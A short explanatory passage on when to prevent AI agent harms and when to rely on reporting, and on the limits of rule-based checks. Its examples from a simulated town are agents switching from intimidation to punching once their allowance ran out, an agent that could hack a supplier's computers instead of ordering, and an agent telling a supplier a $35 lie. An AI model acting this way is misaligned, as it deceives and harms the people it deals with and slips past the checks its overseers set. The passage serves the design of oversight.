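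Prevention is most useful when the harm would be large and hard to undo, and when a simple rule can identify it. It is also valuable when victims are afraid to report, or when neither the agent nor its operator responds to penalties. Reporting is better when most unusual actions turn out to be honest and mistakes are easy to correct.

A check can stop only what its designers thought of. In one run of the simulated town, the rules allowed a limited amount of each offence, and agents that had used up their allowance of intimidation moved on to punching. A check on orders also won't stop an agent that breaks into the supplier's computers instead of placing an order.

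This kind of check also cannot evaluate what a permitted message means. The rules in the simulated town could block a punch, but not an insult or a lie. The supplier could refuse to discuss a rival's offer unless the agent attached a quote signed by the rival. That would have stopped the $35 lie, but also an honest buyer whose other supplier had given a price over the phone.
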